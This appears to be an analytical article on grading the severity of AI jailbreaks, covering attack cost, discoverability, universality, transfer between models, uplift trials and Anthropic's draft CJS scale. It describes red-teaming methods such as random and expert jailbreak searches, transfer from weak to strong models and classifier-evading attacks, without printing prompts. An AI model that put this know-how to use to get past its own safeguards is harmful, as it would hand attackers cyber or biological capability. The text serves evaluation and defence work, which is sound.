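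The dollar figures depend heavily on the method. For cyber attacks on Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost at $24, while the more detailed estimate is $206. An attacker who skipped the quick first check would pay $954. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried, so the study is better evidence about which model is easier to break than about what an attacker would pay.

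The $14,000 figure is a lower bound based on the rule of three. After 1,000 random attacks with no success, up to about 0.3% of the attacks in the pool could still be universal. The pool has more than 100 million combinations, so roughly 300,000 of them could be universal jailbreaks. The researchers calculated the cost of finding one if they were that common. The bound holds only for someone who searches the same pool at random with FAR.AI's tools.

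The study provides little evidence about attackers who work differently. It left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker revises a prompt after each refusal, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible one.

Biology was the only domain where random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models. It helps explain this result that even the Grok and Gemini services rejected at least 80% of plain biological requests before the model answered. But the automatic judge also missed the most real jailbreaks in biology, which makes the result less certain.

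### Money, skill and expert time

All these dollar figures measure the cost of finding a jailbreak. Using it afterwards may cost only a few cents per request, though the user also risks losing the account. Other techniques, like the one in the Amazon report, remain laborious because they require manual steps. A report should give the cost of finding a technique and the cost of using it, because the first matters only to the person who finds it first.

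Skill with AI models made a large difference in FAR.AI's study. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. Each model was weak in nearly the same domains against both sets of attacks, so the expert was mostly exploiting the same weak spots more efficiently. Neither the expert's 500 attacks nor the random ones found anything on the two stronger models.

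Expertise in the harmful field is a different skill from jailbreaking. A chemist with no talent for jailbreaking could copy somebody else's prompt, and would know what to ask and which answers to distrust. A talented jailbreaker who knows no chemistry might get a detailed answer but be unable to tell whether it was wrong. A tester can separate the effects of the two skills by giving the written technique to people who have only one of them and measuring how often each group succeeds.

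The UK's AI Security Institute measures a jailbreak's difficulty in hours of expert work. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, the institute's testers needed six hours to develop a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.5 and could not verify that OpenAI's later fix worked. They also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's release, some within hours. Penligent, a security vendor that summarises those results, adds that the jailbreaks kept working through long agentic tasks. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and blocked them before release, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

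These times are close to those Davies reported for biological misuse and those the institute needed for single malicious questions to Fable 5. The times are hard to compare directly because getting Fable 5 through several steps in a row took much longer.

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both withstood all 1,500 attacks in FAR.AI's leaderboard study. This is compatible with the institute's results, because FAR.AI tested the models after OpenAI had blocked the jailbreaks that the institute reported. FAR.AI's attacks also could not adapt, whereas the institute's testers could change their approach and may have had help from OpenAI. In an earlier test of OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute's testers models with some guardrails removed, let them read its safety monitors' reasoning, and switched off certain defences and enforcement. The team included specialists in both AI attacks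 and biosecurity.

An outsider would have none of those advantages and would have to worry about bans, so the same work would probably take longer. Most likely, these models resist someone who combines tricks from the internet, but a skilled and persistent team can still break them.

### Discoverability and publication

Discoverability is how easily an attacker can find or obtain a technique. It partly depends on how similar the technique is to ones people already know. FAR.AI estimates that anyone could find the building blocks of some of its successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes with a search engine. Exact copies of well-known prompts tend to work less well because developers block them, but Timm and colleagues found that the underlying idea often still works in a new form.

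A tester can roughly estimate how easy a jailbreak is to discover by running a catalogue of known jailbreaks against the model. If the reported technique is a small variation on one of them, other people will probably find it soon. When 0DIN ran such a catalogue against Anthropic's models, 130 known jailbreaks worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension in June cut the Fable 5 test short, so 11 is a minimum.

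Publishing a jailbreak can change its discoverability overnight. Suppose a team spends two weeks developing a jailbreak that works 80% of the time, and somebody posts the full prompt online. The success rate is still 80%, but nobody else needs the two weeks or the team's skill, so a measurement of difficulty from the day before is badly out of date. A screenshot of the answer reveals much less, although other attackers can learn from it that success is possible.

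Publication also alerts the developer, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave observe that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. The danger is greatest between publication and the fix, and it lasts longer if small changes to the prompt get around the fix. Testers should therefore note whether a technique was public when they measured it, and measure again after publication and after each fix. An old jailbreak can also work again when a new model replaces the repaired one. To guard against this, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks that people had found in earlier rounds of testing.

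## Measuring how many tasks and models a jailbreak works on

A jailbreak that works nine times out of ten on one request may fail on all others, so testers also have to measure its breadth (the number of distinct harmful tasks it works on) and how well it transfers to other models.

Breadth matters most when an attack takes many steps. OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks that suit only one task, because serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. The company argues that if each exchange needed its own jailbreak, the effort required would grow exponentially. That is true if a refusal forces the attacker to start again. With a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards at each of 50 exchanges, only about one run in 200 would succeed. An attacker who can retry just the failed exchange needs far less effort, and that effort grows roughly in proportion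 to the number of steps.

### What counts as universal

Developers and testers mean roughly the same thing by "universal", but they measure it differently. In its posts about Fable 5, Anthropic describes a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks "a wide range of cyber capabilities" or an entire class of harmful behaviours. The posts give neither a number of tasks nor a pass mark, so when Anthropic says nobody had found a universal jailbreak, outsiders can't tell how close anyone came to finding one.

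Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, use more exact definitions. For its first jailbreak bounty, Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as one that gets answers to "a defined number of specific harmful questions". When Anthropic tested its Constitutional Classifiers, an early version of its current safety classifiers, a universal jailbreak had to get detailed answers to all ten questions.

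OpenAI's 2025 bounty for GPT-5 also used ten questions on biology and chemistry. To win, an entrant had to get all ten answered with one prompt, starting from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had only five questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) extended the programme to GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward to $50,000, but its announcement doesn't give the number of questions.

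Davies uses "universal" for jailbreaks that let a user carry out a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model, and he sets no fixed number of tasks. When his colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, OpenAI supplied the malicious cyber queries. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute's jailbreak worked on all of them, including when the model acted as an agent over several turns.

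FAR.AI's criterion has the most tasks and the lowest stated pass mark. Timm and colleagues chose 75% partly so that a few badly written requests could not determine the result.

| Where the term appears | Number of tasks | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on Fable 5 | "A wide range", no number | None given |
| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers bounty | 10 | All 10, in detail |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 bounty | 10 | All 10, with one prompt |
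| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty | 5 | All 5, with one prompt |
| UK AI Security Institute | No fixed number | None fixed; all supplied queries in the GPT-5.5 test |
| FAR.AI | 72 in one domain | 75%, or 54 of 72 |

These differences can change whether a technique passes. Suppose a technique has a 90% chance of working on each question, independently of the others. On a single run through the questions, it would pass a five-question test 59% of the time and a ten-question test 35% of the time. It would almost certainly pass FAR.AI's test.

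A technique can also pass FAR.AI's test despite large gaps, because it can miss 18 of the 72 requests. Half of the requests are technical, six from each of six subfields. A technique could therefore fail every technical request about network intrusion, privilege escalation and malware, and still count as universal in cyber if it worked on everything else. It might also fail outside cyber. Most of the universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found by random search worked in only one of its five domains, while those assembled by its expert more often worked in three or more.

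The institute found a jailbreak in Fable 5's launch version that worked for single questions but not for a complete long attack. It might have been classed as universal if tested only on a short set of questions, but it did not meet Davies's definition.

### Building a set of tasks

A tester can choose tasks by listing the steps an attack requires. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-5.6 has three severe cyber scenarios: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a self-spreading attack through widely used software, and a multi-billion-dollar break-in at international banks. Each scenario can supply tasks for finding a way in, gaining control and causing the damage. The tasks have to be distinct, because twenty rewordings of one request test only one task. Anthropic's July draft scores breadth, among other measures, by counting distinct targets, tasks or attack types.

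The requests should also be harmful in themselves. FAR.AI had two experts rate each technical request on whether it made scientific sense, whether it was harmful beyond ordinary uses, and whether somebody could make it sound innocent without changing its substance. This kept out requests that are dangerous only because of a stated motive. For example, a question about getting a gun to shoot a crowd becomes an ordinary question about getting a gun without the motive. If the set included many such requests, a technique that only hides the motive would appear to work on many harmful tasks. The experts agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures often have industrial uses.

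A good set of test tasks covers several fields, with a separate score for each. If a set had equal numbers of cyber and biological tasks, a technique that worked on every cyber task and no biological one would average 50%, which isn't its success rate in either field.

Testers should hold out some tasks, keeping them aside while they choose or improve the technique. Otherwise, a technique that succeeds on a few tasks by luck can appear to work broadly. For example, a weak technique that works on a quarter of all requests would still succeed on at least half of FAR.AI's first eight requests about 11% of the time. Out of 1,000 such techniques, about 114 would look promising. Only about 0.7% of those, or about one technique, would also succeed on at least half of 24 new requests.

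FAR.AI's final stage was less strict because 32 of its 72 requests had already appeared in the first two stages. A technique that worked on all 32 again would need to work on only 22 of the 40 new requests, or 55%, to count as universal. Scoring the new requests separately would remove this advantage.

Testers must keep the technique the same and change only the harmful request. If they adjust the wording for each task, they are partly measuring their own skill. OpenAI's GPT-5 bounty made this distinction in its prizes, offering $25,000 for getting all ten questions answered with one prompt and $10,000 for doing so with several. Starting each task in a clean chat prevents one harmful answer from making the next easier to get.

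Tests in clean chats can miss whether a jailbreak keeps working throughout a real attack, which may need hundreds of actions in one session. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI therefore treats success on several separate questions as only a first check, then tries the jailbreak on longer tests such as CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks for AI agents.

OpenAI used CyberGym to test the best universal jailbreak its automated search had found. With blocking off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With blocking on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and on none after OpenAI improved the safeguards. The jailbreak therefore worked on far fewer tasks against the complete product than against the model alone.

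### When a technique passes eight tasks out of ten

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a jailbreak would help someone carry out a ransomware attack on a company. The tester tries it on ten tasks: listing the company's exposed systems, finding a flaw, writing code to get in through that flaw, stealing passwords, gaining administrator rights, reaching other machines, evading the security software, copying out the data, writing the ransomware and writing the ransom note. The jailbreak works on eight of the tasks but fails on writing the code to get in and writing the ransom note.

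Its score of 80% would be above FAR.AI's mark but would fail every one of the bounties' all-or-nothing tests. Neither result is much help here. The ransom note hardly matters because the attacker can write it without a model. An attacker with no other way into the company needs the code to get in before they can use the stolen passwords or the ransomware. An attacker who has already bought an employee's password doesn't need that code, and the jailbreak covers nearly everything else.

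A second technique that works only on the code for gaining access would score 10%, but it would supply what the first lacks, so someone with both could complete the attack. The tester should report the result for each step, identify the essential steps, and note whether other tools or known jailbreaks could supply any that are missing. The tester should also run more trials on the essential steps, since an attacker who fails at one can try again.

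### Transfer between models

A jailbreak can work for every task on one model and fail on another, so 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* separately measures the share of vendors, models and subjects affected. It gives vendors more weight than models, which is sensible because models from the same company often share training methods and filters. Success against a model that rarely refuses is weak evidence that a technique will transfer. 0DIN also requires a technique to work on at least one model outside Grok, Mistral and Command R, which it considers too willing to break content rules.

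Jailbreaks transfer between models partly because different models process text in similar ways. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) studied 20 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in all 380 pairings of a source and a target. It found that the more similar two models' internal representations were, the more vulnerable they tended to be to the same jailbreaks. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer. Strong jailbreaks sometimes transferred between dissimilar models too, so a developer cannot rule out transfer just because a competitor's model is built differently.

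Commercial models are harder targets for such attacks, partly because separate filters may protect them. For *JailBound* (2026), researchers tuned attacks on a small open model, Qwen2.5-14B, and ran them unchanged on other models. The attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but far more often on several open models from other families.

A transfer rate like this should be compared with the rate of harmful answers to plain requests. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers tested attack images made on another small Qwen model. GPT-5 gave harmful answers 26% of the time with the attack and 24% without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them 20% of the time with the attack and 30% without it, so the attack seems to have backfired. Someone who saw only the 20% might have thought the attack partly worked. The researchers found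 that the size of the model used to make an attack affects how well it transfers, so attacks made on larger models might do better. Both target models date from 2025, so these rates may not apply to current models.

Some other studies found much stronger transfer. *PAST2HARM* (2026), a study of image-generating models, reports success rates above 50% on a model that the attack prompts were not made for. Xu and colleagues found that some attacks on language models succeeded more often on the model they were transferred to than on the original one, and that weaker models were the most vulnerable. This can happen because success depends on the target's defences as well as on the technique. An attacker might therefore develop a technique on a model that is easy to attack and then use it on a more capable one.

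To measure transfer, a tester can run the same prompts and tasks on each model, along with the plain requests without the jailbreak. If the technique fails, the tester can allow a fixed number of small changes, since an attacker would probably try them. The tester can report that result separately, because success after ten revisions is a different finding from success with the original prompt.

If a jailbreak works on models from several developers, the person who found it should tell all of them, and ideally also the developers of similar models that nobody has tested. OpenAI can update its own classifiers, but the update doesn't protect users of Gemini or Grok, and it may not protect every model OpenAI sells. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the confidentiality terms of bounties do not clearly allow finders to tell other developers. Publishing the jailbreak is also riskier, since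 it may remain usable until the slowest developer has fixed it. The developer of an open-weight model can improve the next version but cannot fix the copies people have already downloaded.

### What a failed search proves

The UK's AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol, but FAR.AI found none. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, evidently sees no contradiction, because he and Barton-Cooper cite a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol in their article as evidence that even the most advanced models have such jailbreaks.

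OpenAI's repairs between the two tests and FAR.AI's use of fixed attacks may each explain some of the difference. FAR.AI also had only ordinary access, whereas the institute's testers knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, could read the safety monitor's reasoning and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. FAR.AI screened GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning level, but this probably made the model easier to break, so it does not explain why FAR.AI's attacks failed.

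Finding a universal jailbreak proves that one existed for the version tested, but failing to find one shows only that they are uncommon among the attacks the team was sampling. By the rule of three, FAR.AI's pool could still contain roughly 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The expert's 500 attacks add some evidence, but the rule does not apply to them because they were not a random sample.

FAR.AI's result is still informative because the same attacks produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, which shows that the search could find them where they were common. A report of a failed search is most informative if it defines "universal", states how many attempts were made and what access the attackers had, and names another model on which the same search succeeded.

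A later search for jailbreaks can succeed after an earlier one has failed, as happened with Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. In the first bounty, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nobody got all ten answers with a single jailbreak.

Anthropic then ran a public demo from February 3 to 10, 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 researchers took part in more than 300,000 chats. Four teams earned a total of $55,000 for universal, near-universal or multiple jailbreaks. Anthropic later counted one universal jailbreak. The classifiers changed between the two tests, so the extra attackers may not be the only reason for the different result.

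Anthropic has since introduced new classifiers that it says are more robust and refuse fewer harmless requests. But attacks have improved too. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models up to Opus 4.6. The strongest, an automated method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, evaded the classifiers almost every time.

That study did not cover Fable 5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of that model, but its tests left out Boundary Point Jailbreaking and other adaptive methods.

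## Measuring what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities

A jailbreak can work on every task and still do little harm if attackers could already do the same things with other tools. Testers therefore measure uplift, or capability gain, which is what the jailbroken model lets an attacker do beyond what those tools allow. In its July draft, Anthropic includes vulnerability scanners and public collections of attack code among those tools.

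Measuring uplift means comparing how well an attacker does with and without the jailbroken model, given the same time, money and other tools. If the attacker succeeds 30% of the time with the model and 25% without it, the uplift is five percentage points. A ratio can make a tiny change look large, since going from one success in a million attempts to two doubles the rate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends absolute figures for this reason, noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

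Most published studies compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet, but an attacker without the jailbreak can still ask the protected model harmless questions. So if the model in such a study has no safeguards, the result is roughly an upper limit on what jailbreaking it could add.

### Novices and experts

Uplift depends on the attacker. If a jailbroken model explains how to break into a network through a well-known flaw, a student with no security training may gain a small chance of success, while a professional intruder saves a few hours. If the model finds a previously unknown flaw, the professional may gain much more than the student, who might not know how to use it.

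The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may get more uplift than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts are more likely to gain speed and help with troubleshooting than entirely new abilities.

Skilled teams also benefited more from AI in a cybersecurity contest run by the training company Hack The Box. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams became considerably more productive with AI, but less skilled ones did not do as well. The company did not assign AI at random, so the teams that used it may have differed from the others in other ways.

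Unreliable answers help experts more than novices. If a model lists twenty supposed flaws and only one is real, an expert can pick it out, but a novice may waste weeks on the others. Anthropic's draft assigns a lower capability gain in such cases because the attacker still has to supply the expert judgement.

The number of people in each group also matters. Suppose a jailbreak raises the chance of a successful attack from 0.1% to 0.3% for 10,000 novices, and from 40% to 60% for 50 experts. That would mean about 20 more successful attacks by novices and 10 more by experts, though the experts' attacks might do more damage. A single average would not show how the additional attacks are split between the two groups.

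### Comparing the model's answers

The quickest way to estimate uplift is to repeat the task on weaker public models, as Anthropic did after the Amazon report. This takes only hours and needs no volunteers. Each model should get the same number of attempts, because a model that writes working attack code once in fifty tries is not equivalent to one that does it every time. The tester should also record whether the weaker model needed a jailbreak too.

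Comparing answers one at a time can miss a gain that builds up over a whole attack. If an attack has five steps and the attacker has a 50% chance of completing each one, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. A model that raises each chance to 60% raises the overall success rate to about 8%, which is about two and a half times as high.

Experts can also grade what people produce with the model's help. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, used this method on an unreleased model. In the study, 527 non-experts planned hypothetical attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. One group used only internet search, another used the model from the start, and a third planned without the model, then revised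 the plan with it a day later.

Two technical and two operational experts graded each plan without knowing whether the model had helped, and more experts joined when these four disagreed too much. An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans.

| Domain | Assisted plans with instructions rated expert-level or better | Material uplift over public tools |
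|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The chemical and radiological ratings were almost identical, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. An answer can therefore impress an expert without adding much to what a search engine provides, so experts also need to grade plans made without the model. Amazon later retrained the model and updated its filters, and in a new test it no longer exceeded the thresholds. The method's main weakness is that nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could only predict whether they would work.

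### A cyber trial and how quickly it aged

In a controlled trial, people attempt the task itself, and researchers randomly assign who gets the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned one from the research organisation RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people attempted three simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. About half could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

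On the easiest attack, access to AI raised completion rates by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which suggests that AI helped them get started more than finish.

The models' safeguards also affected the results. Half the participants with AI access encountered refusals, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups. The trial therefore measured what people could do with partly protected models, and a good jailbreak might have helped them more.

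A month later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, reported tests of newer AI agents on the same challenges. Claude Code, a programming tool that lets a model run commands itself, solved each one in under an hour using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The total cost was less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and the researchers intervened only when processes stalled.

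This shows how quickly evidence of low uplift can become outdated, although it was not another trial with novices. The participants in the earlier trial had struggled for up to eight hours while using chatbots for advice, but less than a year later a public tool could do the work for them. A grade for a new jailbreak should not rely on a trial that used older models, especially if the newer models can act on their own.

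### A biology trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with physical laboratory work. Over eight weeks in mid-2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without safety classifiers.

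Only four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the results are consistent with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% without it), but even this difference could have been due to chance. They also got further in most of the intermediate steps. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

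Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that bad AI advice contributed to the novices' failures, which one interpretation had attributed to a lack of hands-on skill that no chatbot can provide. The original study recorded 56 people with AI as having requested the right DNA fragments for one task, but many had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 used both the right fragments and the right method. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift.

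Novices gained far more from AI on tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used eight sets of tasks, ranging from multiple-choice questions to programming. According to the biosecurity review, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The study had only 57 participants, 10 without a science background and 47 with scientific and programming experience. A jailbreak that gets good answers about biology may therefore help someone a lot with planning but much less with lab work.

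Trials with people also take too long for urgent decisions like the one about Fable 5 in June. Developers can run these trials before releasing a model, then use quicker tests to check whether a particular jailbreak gives access to the same abilities.

### End-to-end attack exercises

An AI agent can also attempt a complete attack on a simulated network, known as a cyber range. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tests seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges, one involving a 32-step attack on a corporate network and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. The models got further when they had more computing power, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. A tester who gives a jailbroken model little computing power may therefore underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do with it.

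A tester can measure a jailbreak's uplift on a range by giving the jailbroken model and the best public alternative the same budget and comparing how far they get. The comparison stops being useful once both finish the range. In December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest range AISI had built, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*. The range simulated the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

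Completing an exercise does not prove that a model could break into a well-defended company. Sperisen and colleagues point out that many exercises use vulnerable systems that nobody is defending. They recommend adding people who can detect and counter the attack, though this makes the exercise more expensive and makes its results depend on the defenders' skill.

### The jailbreak tax

Some jailbreaks make a model worse at the task, so it may agree to help and then answer badly. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this loss of ability in *The Jailbreak Tax*. Because it is difficult to check whether instructions for a weapon are correct, they trained models to refuse harmless questions in subjects such as mathematics, then used jailbreaks to get answers they could mark. The jailbreaks got past the refusals, but accuracy fell by 92% in the worst case.

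Jailbreaks reduce accuracy much less in stronger models. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark accuracy under their 28 jailbreaks, while Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Of those jailbreaks, 19 disguised the request with a cipher that the model had to decode before it could answer, and the stronger models could decode ciphers that Haiku could not.

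Jailbreaks reduced performance more on tasks that required more reasoning. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the benchmark that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that relied most on recalling facts. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40%. One possible reason for this larger loss is that small errors build up over many steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete a 20-step task without an error 36% of the time. If a jailbreak reduced its accuracy at each step by 7.7%, that would fall to 7%.

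These averages include jailbreaks that a capable attacker would avoid. Boundary Point Jailbreaking lowered Opus 4.6's performance by only 2% at the highest setting while evading nearly all the classifiers' blocks. In OpenAI's CyberGym test, GPT-5.6 Sol likewise showed almost no loss on agentic tasks when blocking was off. Developers should therefore measure the tax for the jailbreak they are grading and not assume that it will protect them. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic also advise developers not to rely on the tax when arguing that a model is safe.

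### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Even if a jailbroken model's answers stay the same, their uplift can disappear as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. It imagines an attacker jailbreaking a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool can. The jailbreak is serious because it gives the attacker a way into a huge number of systems whose owners don't know they are exposed.

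If somebody jailbreaks a model to find Log4Shell today, the capability gain is zero, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. In Anthropic's words, the level changes "because the baseline moved". A grade therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the tester compared the model with.

Log4Shell is an easy case because making the flaw public also helped defenders, who could then look for it and patch their systems. The baseline also rises when another company releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, but then attackers gain the ability before defenders have fixed anything. The measured uplift of the next jailbreak falls in both cases, but the world has become safer only in the first.

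### If everyone compares with the least protected model

This difference matters because developers use similar comparisons to choose their safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the published safety frameworks in which companies specify the safeguards that each dangerous capability requires. As of October 2025, at least six developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to competitors' models when assessing how much risk their own would add. A company might therefore weaken its safeguards because a competitor had released a similar model with weaker ones.

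If each developer does this, standards can drift downward. Suppose ten models come out one after another, and each raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point over the last. Every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, but together the models would raise that chance by ten points. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns about this effect and finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a model with technology from before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available.

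The evaluation of Beam, an open-weight model that Reflection released in November, shows how the choice of baseline can affect a study. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection rates the model's risk as "Limited" in four areas because it adds nothing material compared with similar open-weight models. For biology, the company ran a small trial in which ten novices used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Nobody worked without AI, so the trial could not have detected even a very large benefit shared by both models.

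Risks from different sources cannot always be added together. *marginal risk is bs*, an essay criticising marginal-risk comparisons, argues that ten companies that each add 1% to the risk in a month add 10% together. A commenter gave an example where two developers already made the danger so high that a third added less than three percentage points. The author accepted the correction but noted that addition is more accurate when the risks are small. Most jailbreaks are probably closer to that case, since no single one makes a catastrophe nearly certain.

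Developers can reasonably argue that if an equally capable model is open to everyone, restricting another one inconveniences its legitimate users while attackers switch to the open one. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds minimal risk if it only provides abilities that are already cheap and easy to obtain. But it also notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available.

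The reply therefore depends on an accurate comparison. Williams and colleagues note that companies struggle to measure even their own models' dangerous abilities and may not know what safeguards a competitor has. Two models with slightly different strengths can also be more harmful together than either is alone. An attacker might use one to find a flaw and the other to exploit it, in which case restricting either would help.

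Developers can avoid much of the confusion by reporting uplift against two baselines. Comparison with today's public tools helps predict whether restricting one model would stop anyone. Comparison with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, shows whether attackers are becoming more capable overall. If uplift over the 2023 tools keeps rising while uplift over current tools stays near zero, restricting one model will achieve little, but the case for rules covering all models is stronger. Anthropic's 2025 safety framework was based on similar reasoning. Under it, the company could lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, but would then call for US regulation to reduce the total risk.

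## Combining the measurements into a severity grade

Once a tester has measured a jailbreak's success rate, breadth and uplift, somebody has to combine the results into a grade that other people can act on. Most research is little help with this. Jiang, Li and colleagues point out that mainstream evaluation methods measure only whether a jailbreak worked, not how severe the harm is. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which sorts jailbreaks into five levels.

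### The CJS draft

Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the points.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0: no further, and scoring stops | 4: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many distinct targets, tasks or attack types it works on | 0: a single vulnerability | Many targets or tasks |
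| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and prompting skill an attacker who has the technique needs to produce an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | 0: it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Full score: it is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

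The examples for ease of weaponization come from Anthropic's June announcement of the scale, which Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reproduces. Mitchell's *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (2026) describes a middle step for discoverability, which covers techniques that a standard red-team effort would find.

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using AI models. A jailbreak that produces expert-level attack code after a week of delicate prompting would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

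The success rate affects the grade through ease of weaponization rather than through its own axis, since a technique that fails 49 times out of 50 takes more work to use. Transfer to other developers' models adds no points, because breadth covers only targets, tasks and attack types.

The total places the jailbreak at one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means four or five, a critical jailbreak is roughly 64 to 125 times as serious as a low one. Mitchell's example of CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and his example of CJS-0 is getting the model to produce a database attack that common tutorials already teach.

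The calculated level is a minimum. Graders can raise it if they think the points understate the risk, for example because no fix is possible soon or because the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another unresolved one, but they cannot lower it. This keeps a developer from calculating a high score and then explaining it away. But a developer that wants a low grade can still argue for low scores on the axes before the level is calculated, especially for zero capability gain.

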